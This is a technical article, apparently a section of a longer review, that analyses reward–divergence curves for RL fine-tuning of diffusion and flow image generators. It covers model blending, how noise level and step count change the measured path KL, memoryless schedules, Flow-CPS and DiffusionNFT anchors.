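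With λ above 1, Manujith and colleagues saw worse-looking images with artefacts like those of reward hacking. They suggest that the blended Gaussian's spread can become invalid at these values. But their theorem assumes that the two models' steps have equal spread, in which case the blend has that same spread for every λ and can't become invalid. The artefacts may come from the excessive push in the table above, or they may match what a model trained with too weak a penalty would produce. Telling which is true requires models retrained at those strengths.

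For flow models, Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, blend predicted velocities with the same weights. They tested the rule on a distribution over a single number, with 70% of its mass around −2.5 and 30% around 2.5. The reward was 0.1 times the number and β was 0.3. The exact tilt raises the right-hand peak's share from 30% to about 70%, and at λ = 2 the share would reach about 93%. The blended samples closely matched the exact curves. The test is mild because the difference in reward between the peaks, divided by β, is only 0.5/0.3 = 1.7 nats. Jin and colleagues are more optimistic than Manujith and colleagues about λ above 1, and report that such values improve fine-tuned models on several rewards, including text rendering.

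### What a curve costs

One of Cheng and colleagues' training runs took about 96,000 generated images to converge. Training a separate model for each of their six strengths would therefore take about 576,000 images, and testing each model once on the 1,000 prompts would take another 6,000.

Blending needs one training run, but each blended test image takes about as much compute as two ordinary ones because both networks run at every step. Cheng and colleagues measured 11.11 seconds against 5.46 when blending two fine-tuned models. The same six points take the equivalent of 107,000 images: 96,000 for training, 1,000 for testing the fine-tuned model alone, and 5 × 2,000 for testing the blends. That is less than a fifth of the compute needed to train a model for each point. Each further point adds 2,000 images instead of 97,000, which matters when a comparison counts the compute each method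 uses for its sweep.

The saving shrinks if the blended model is deployed, because each image takes twice the compute to generate. After about 96,000 images, the extra passes have used as much compute as generating the images for one more training run. For text, *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* recommends finding a promising strength by blending and then retraining at that strength, which is a sensible compromise.

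A faster method may work for λ below 1. For blending several rewards, Cheng and colleagues also offer a version that picks one network at random at each step, with probability equal to its weight. They prove that this gives the same distribution in the limit of small steps, and it took 5.64 seconds per image. They rule it out for the KL coefficient because 1 − λ can be negative, but that happens only when λ is above 1.

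### Whose curve is it?

Each point on a blended curve is a sampler whose reward and divergence can be measured, so it is a valid lower estimate of the frontier. Training at β/λ would not necessarily reach the same point.

In the earlier two-feature example comparing penalties with early stopping, the unpenalised model also drifted in a feature that earned no reward. Blending that model with the reference scales both shifts by the same factor, so the unrewarded drift remains the same fraction of the total. At every divergence, the blended model earns 20% less reward than the penalised runs, and changing λ doesn't close the gap.

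The basis coefficient still matters because the blend can change the length of the correction learned in training but not its direction, and Zheng and colleagues' rotation experiment showed how much direction affects image quality. A developer who wants to stay at λ ≤ 1, where the approximation is safest, needs to train at the weakest penalty worth considering, but a run with a weak penalty is most likely to learn wasteful drift. A stronger penalty gives a correction with less wasteful drift but requires λ above 1 to reach high rewards.

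Comparing blended curves from two training methods compares each method combined with blending, at whatever basis coefficient each group chose. Retraining at one strength near each end of the curve would check whether blending can stand in for the training method, as long as the check covers divergence and a held-out metric as well as reward. A test that takes less compute needs only two models trained at different coefficients. Their blends, set to the same effective coefficient, should have the same reward and divergence. If they don't, the curve depends on the basis model.

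## How the sampler changes the measured divergence

Two reward–divergence curves are comparable only if both groups measured divergence the same way. Developers can sample the same velocity network with different amounts of fresh noise, including none, and with different numbers of steps. Both choices change the path KL between a fine-tuned model and its reference, even if neither network changes.

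### The noise level

For the Flow-GRPO sampler, Liu and colleagues derive the per-step KL as

KL_t = (Δt/2) · ( σ_t(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ_t )² · ‖v_θ − v_ref‖²,

where Δt is the length of the step and σ_t is the strength of the added noise. They set σ_t = a·√(t/(1 − t)), where a is the noise level. With this schedule, the first term in the bracket becomes (a/2)·√((1 − t)/t) and the second becomes (1/a)·√((1 − t)/t), so

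KL_t = (Δt/2) · ((1 − t)/t) · (1/a + a/2)² · ‖v_θ − v_ref‖².

The two terms in a reflect opposite effects of noise. More noise makes two Gaussians with different means harder to tell apart, which lowers the KL. But the sampler also compensates for the noise it adds by relying more on the network's prediction, so a given velocity difference moves the two means further apart, by a factor of 1 + a²/2. At low noise levels the first effect dominates.

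| Noise level a | (1/a + a/2)² | KL relative to a = 0.7 | β equivalent to 0.04 at a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101.0 | 31.9 | 0.00125 |
| 0.3 | 12.1 | 3.8 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 5.06 | 1.6 | 0.025 |
| 0.7 | 3.16 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 2.25 | 0.71 | 0.056 |
| 1.41 | 2.00 | 0.63 | 0.063 |

The measured KL between the same two networks is about 32 times as large at a = 0.1 as at a = 0.7, so β = 0.04 at a = 0.7 matches about β = 0.00125 at a = 0.1. This assumes the same noisy images and the same velocity gap. In a real run, the noise level also affects which images the sampler visits and what the model learns from them, so the equivalent β is a starting point for tuning. The conversion applies only to code that keeps the divisor 2σ² in the KL.

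Liu and colleagues varied a in a text-rendering experiment. Learning was slow at a = 0.1, sped up as a rose to 0.7, and was no faster at 1.0. Higher values spoiled the images so badly that the reward was zero. They attribute the slow learning at 0.1 to a lack of exploration. But if β was the same in every run, the same arithmetic makes the penalty about 32 times as strong at 0.1 as at 0.7, which would also slow learning. Repeating the runs with the penalty off, as in their comparison of step counts, would separate the two explanations.

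### The number of steps

The path KL adds up the per-step values, so it depends on how many steps there are. Suppose that the steps are evenly spaced and that the velocity gap is the same at every step. With N steps, the sum of Δt·(1 − t)/t comes to

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) − 1,

which is 1.93 for 10 steps and 3.28 for 40. The 40-step sampler therefore gives about 1.7 times the KL of the 10-step one. The sum never settles, because (1 − t)/t has no upper limit near t = 0 and a finer grid puts steps closer to it. Each doubling of the step count adds about 0.69.

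The ratio of the 40-step divergence to the 10-step divergence depends on which steps a program counts and whether it sums or averages them. The last step contributes 0.9 of the 1.93 at 10 steps. A program that leaves it out would get 1.03 at 10 steps and 2.30 at 40, a ratio of 2.2. A program that averages over steps instead of summing would show the divergence falling as steps are added, with the 40-step value 0.42 times the 10-step value.

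The assumption of a constant gap matters even more. If the gap shrinks in proportion to t, the sum barely changes, from 0.165 for 10 steps to 0.167 for 40. The gap between two perfectly trained flow models with smooth image distributions shrinks this way near the end of sampling. A path KL that keeps rising as steps are added is therefore a sign that the networks' predictions still differ when the image is almost clean.

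Real schedules are often shifted, meaning they take more of their steps while the image is still very noisy. One such schedule is t = 3u/(1 + 2u), with u evenly spaced. For a constant gap and 10 steps, it gives a sum of 1.20 instead of 1.93. A paper that reports only its number of steps therefore does not give enough information to reproduce its KL.

Liu and colleagues train with 10 steps because this is more than four times as fast as training with 40 and reaches the same reward. Their training logs therefore contain 10-step values, which should not be plotted with a path KL measured at 40 steps.

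### Sampling without noise

As a approaches zero, the factor (1/a + a/2)² grows without limit. Without noise, each model's step from x_t leads to a single point. If the two networks' outputs differ at all, the reference model assigns zero probability to the fine-tuned model's step, and the per-step KL is infinite.

The path KL of a noise-free sampler can be infinite even when the finished images are close, because it compares the models at each sampling step. Suppose that an image is a single number, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference model, and that fine-tuning raises the mean by 0.1 without changing the variance. The endpoint KL is 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats, but the path KL is infinite.

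Zheng et al. and Liu et al. both evaluate their models with 40 noise-free steps. For Flow-GRPO, the logged KL describes noisy 10-step runs, while the reward and quality tables describe images made without noise. If a network is an exact flow model, the noisy and noise-free samplers draw from the same distribution of images in the limit of small steps. Zheng et al. call this property forward consistency. They argue that training on noisy denoising steps risks losing it, so they train on freshly noised images to keep it. Where it is lost, the logged path KL does not bound how far the evaluated images have moved.

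A noise-free sampler assigns each image a probability, so the endpoint KL can in principle be computed. The calculation requires estimating how much the velocity field expands or contracts around the image at every step, and Liu and colleagues rejected it as too computationally intensive for training.

### Why the path KL is never the smaller one

The proof takes a few lines. Write τ for everything that happens in a sampling run before the finished image x_0. The probability of a whole run is then p(x_0) · p(τ | x_0), for either model. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the models, and averaging over runs of the fine-tuned one, gives

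path KL = E[ ln( p_θ(x_0)/p_ref(x_0) ) ] + E[ ln( p_θ(τ | x_0)/p_ref(τ | x_0) ) ].

The first term is the endpoint KL. The second is an average of KL divergences, one for each finished image, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if, for each finished image, the two models have the same distribution over the paths that lead to it. The left-hand side is the sum of per-step KLs, by the chain rule that Han and colleagues use. Tang also allows the starting noise to change, which adds the divergence between the two starting distributions. The fine-tuned models compared here start from the same noise as their reference, so that term is zero.

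The gap between path KL and endpoint KL can remain even at the training optimum. In the first section's example, where only half of the starting noises can lead to a correct image, the best model under a path-KL penalty at β = 0.25 passes 49% of the time. Its path KL is 0.78 nats on that half of the noises and zero on the other, or 0.39 on average. If incorrect images from the two halves look alike, the endpoint KL is only 0.21 nats. The tilted distribution at 0.39 nats would pass about 60% of the time, so the path-KL penalty includes divergence that doesn't appear in the model's images.

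### The memoryless schedule

The excess in that example arises because the starting noise still influences the finished image. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove this influence with a schedule they call memoryless. In Flow-GRPO's notation, the schedule is σ_t = √(2t/(1 − t)), or a = √2 ≈ 1.41, the value that minimizes (1/a + a/2)². The noise level is infinite at the start, which erases the starting point, and falls to zero as the image becomes clean. For diffusion models, the memoryless schedule gives the DDPM sampler.

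Under this schedule, the path KL equals the endpoint KL at the optimum. The optimal model makes each sampling run exp(r(x_0)/β)/Z times as likely as the reference model does, and Z is the same for every starting noise. This ratio depends only on the final image x_0, so p_θ(τ | x_0) equals p_ref(τ | x_0) and the second term in the proof is zero. Before training reaches the optimum, the path KL can be larger than the endpoint KL.

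For two exact flow models, the agreement holds whether or not either is an optimum, because memoryless sampling is the reverse of the same noising process for both. This gives a conversion for other noise levels. An exact model visits the same distribution of noisy images at every a, as long as the steps are small, so only the factor in a changes:

path KL = ½ · (1/a + a/2)² · endpoint KL.

At a = 0.7 the path KL is 1.6 times the endpoint KL, and at a = 0.1 it is 50 times. Networks trained by reinforcement learning are not exact flow models, so the formula roughly estimates the size of the effect but isn't accurate enough to correct published numbers.

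Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that a model fine-tuned with the memoryless schedule can sample at any noise level, including zero, and still draw from the tilted distribution. No other schedule in the family they study has this property. The property also removes the mismatch between noisy training and noise-free evaluation. In their one-dimensional demonstration, fine-tuning with constant noise gave biased distributions, while the memoryless schedule matched the target.

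Flow-GRPO's noise schedule also grows without bound as t approaches 1, so with infinitely small steps the final sample would be independent of the starting noise for any a above zero. But the dependence fades very slowly when a is small. If an image contained only noise, the correlation between the noise at t = 0.9 and at t = 0.1 would be 0.98 at a = 0.1, 0.34 at a = 0.7 and 0.01 at a = √2. With ten steps, the bias from the starting noise can therefore be substantial at the values of a people use.

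*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) gives the training loss for any noise schedule and describes the memoryless schedule as a sufficient condition for reaching the tilted distribution. A developer can still use the loss with a less noisy schedule, but its optimum is no longer guaranteed to be the tilted distribution.

### Flow-CPS

Wang and Yu explain why the memoryless schedule is hard to use with ten steps. Flow-GRPO's update removes some of the predicted noise to make room for fresh noise, but the amounts balance only when the steps are tiny. At a = 0.7, a step from t = 0.2 to t = 0.1 should leave noise of strength 0.1, but by their formula it leaves 0.131, and at a = √2 it leaves 0.225. The reward model then scores visibly noisy pictures. Zheng et al. saw a related effect when they compared samplers for collecting training images, where noise-free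 samplers did better, especially on PickScore.

Wang and Yu's replacement, Flow-CPS, changes how the sampler combines its ingredients. At each step, the network's velocity v gives a predicted clean image, x_t − t·v, and a predicted noise, x_t + (1 − t)·v. To move from t to s = t − Δt, Flow-CPS takes

x_s = (1 − s) · (predicted image) + s·cos φ · (predicted noise) + s·sin φ · (fresh noise),

with φ = ηπ/2. The setting η runs from 0, which adds no fresh noise, to 1, which replaces all of the predicted noise. Since cos²φ + sin²φ = 1, the total noise has strength s whatever the value of η.

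Both predictions depend on the velocity, so a velocity gap changes both. Working out the difference between the two models' means, and dividing by the variance of the fresh noise, gives

KL_t = ( Δt + s(1 − t)(1 − cos φ) )² / ( 2s² sin²φ ) · ‖v_θ − v_ref‖².

The table gives the multiplier of the squared velocity gap for three samplers with a step size of 0.1. DanceGRPO, another GRPO method for image generators, keeps σ_t constant, as Wang and Yu describe.

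| Position t | Flow-GRPO, a = 0.7 | DanceGRPO, σ = 0.7 | Flow-CPS, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.108 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.157 |
| 0.2 | 0.633 | 0.400 | 1.52 |

The three samplers agree halfway through but disagree at both ends, so no single factor converts one column into another. If a model differs from its reference mainly in composition, most of its velocity gap is at high t, and DanceGRPO's sampler gives a much larger KL than Flow-GRPO's. If the model differs mainly in fine detail, Flow-GRPO's sampler gives the larger KL.

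The last step of Flow-CPS has s = 0 and adds no noise, so its KL is infinite and any sum over steps has to leave it out. A penalty that doesn't divide by the noise variance, like Wang and Yu's log-probability, stays finite but is not in nats.

Flow-CPS is also more sensitive to the step count, because for a given η its fresh noise doesn't shrink with the step size. With a constant velocity gap and the last step left out, its multipliers add up to 2.7 for 10 steps, 4.5 for 40 and 16 for 400. The corresponding sums for Flow-GRPO at a = 0.7 are 1.6, 3.6 and 7.2. Wang and Yu describe a variant that scales the noise with √Δt and approaches the Flow-GRPO sampler as the steps become small.

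### What a velocity anchor estimates

Methods such as DiffusionNFT compare velocities at freshly noised images instead of along sampling runs, so training produces no per-step KL to log. The squared velocity gap can still estimate a KL if its weighting is right. For two exact flow models, the path-KL formula at a = √2 gives

endpoint KL = average over t of ((1 − t)/t) · ‖v_θ − v_ref‖²,

with t drawn evenly between 0 and 1 and the noised images coming from the fine-tuned model. If the noised images come from the reference model instead, the same expression estimates the KL in the opposite direction, KL(p_ref ‖ p_θ).

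Most anchors omit the weight (1 − t)/t or use a different one. For an image that is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, we compare two fine-tuned models with nearly the same endpoint KL. All values below assume exact models and very small steps.

| Change from the reference | Endpoint KL | Path KL, a = 0.7 | Path KL, a = 0.1 | Anchor with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean raised by 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 16.2 | 0.50 |
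| Standard deviation halved | 0.32 | 0.50 | 16.1 | 0.20 |

The path KLs are on very different scales, but under each one the shifted and narrowed models are about equally far from the reference. Under the equal-weight anchor, the shifted model is two and a half times as far away as the narrowed one. At least in this example, the anchor therefore penalises lost variety less, relative to a shift, than a KL penalty would. A plot with the anchor on its horizontal axis would also favour methods that narrow the distribution.

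DiffusionNFT raises a further question, which is what the anchor measures distance from. Its loss compares a noised image's true velocity v with two blends of the current model and the model that collected the images, v_old. Let r be the image's reward rescaled to between 0 and 1, and write b for the setting that Zheng et al. call β, which is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Multiplying out the loss gives, apart from a constant,

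b² · ‖v_θ − v_old‖² − 2b(2r − 1) · (v_θ − v_old) · (v − v_old).

The first term, with weight b², anchors the model's velocity to that of the collecting model. The second moves the model towards images with r above one half and away from the rest. No term refers to the pretrained model. The collecting model is frozen only within a round of training, although *MeanFlowNFT* (2026), which extends the method to generators that predict an average velocity, describes it as frozen. After each round, it moves part of the way towards the current model. Zheng et al. found that training collapsed when the current model was copied outright and was impractical when the collecting model moved too slowly. Like GARDO's resets, this anchor limits how far the model moves in each round, but the total distance can still grow.

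Zheng et al. also tested how to weight the loss over t. Training was more stable with more weight on large t, and the weight 1 − t led to collapse. The KL weighting (1 − t)/t favours small t even more. A weighting that trains well can therefore be a poor measure of divergence, so a group that uses an anchor in training still needs to compute the KL separately.

### Which values can share an axis

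Path KLs from two methods can share a horizontal axis only if both use the same sampler, noise schedule, number of steps, step spacing and reference model. The reference model's guidance also has to match, because the guided and unguided versions of a network predict different velocities. So do the units, since some programs sum over the values in an image and others average.

If two Flow-GRPO-style curves use the same steps and differ only in noise level a, dividing each KL value by (1/a + a/2)² puts them on about the same scale. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general form. It models each denoising step as a Gaussian with mean κ·x_t + Ω·s and variance σ², where s is the network's score and the sampler fixes κ, Ω and σ. The per-step KL is then Ω²/(2σ²) times the squared gap between the two scores. A group that has saved the squared gaps by step can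 replace Ω and σ with another sampler's values. Lee and colleagues count Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO and Flow-CPS as instances of their framework, but DiffusionNFT does not reduce exactly to it.

Reweighting old gaps remains an approximation, because the other sampler would have visited other noisy images. Measuring again is safer and takes little compute:

1. Choose one sampler for every method, for example Flow-GRPO's at a = 0.7 with ten evenly spaced steps, and count all ten for every method.
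2. For each checkpoint, generate images for the same prompts with that sampler, and store the noisy image at every step.
3. Run the original reference model on each stored image, with the same guidance for every method.
4. Sum the squared velocity differences over all the numbers in the image, multiply by the step's weight, add up the steps and average over runs.

With 1,000 prompts, this needs about 20,000 network evaluations per checkpoint, the same number as generating 500 images at 40 steps without guidance. It works for any method that produces a velocity, including DiffusionNFT models and the blends from the previous section. It doesn't work for best-of-N, which draws N images from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. That method has no fine-tuned velocity, so developers have to measure its divergence on finished images.

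The rewards should come from the same noisy runs as the divergences, or at least be reported for those runs alongside the rewards from noise-free images. Otherwise each point's reward and divergence come from different sets of images. Repeating the measurement at a second noise level is a useful check on the divergence axis. For exact flow models, changing a multiplies every divergence by the same factor, so the order of the methods stays the same. If the order changes between a = 0.7 and a = 0.3, at least one of the networks has lost the property that makes its noisy and noise-free images agree, and its path KL is a poor guide to the images that people would see.
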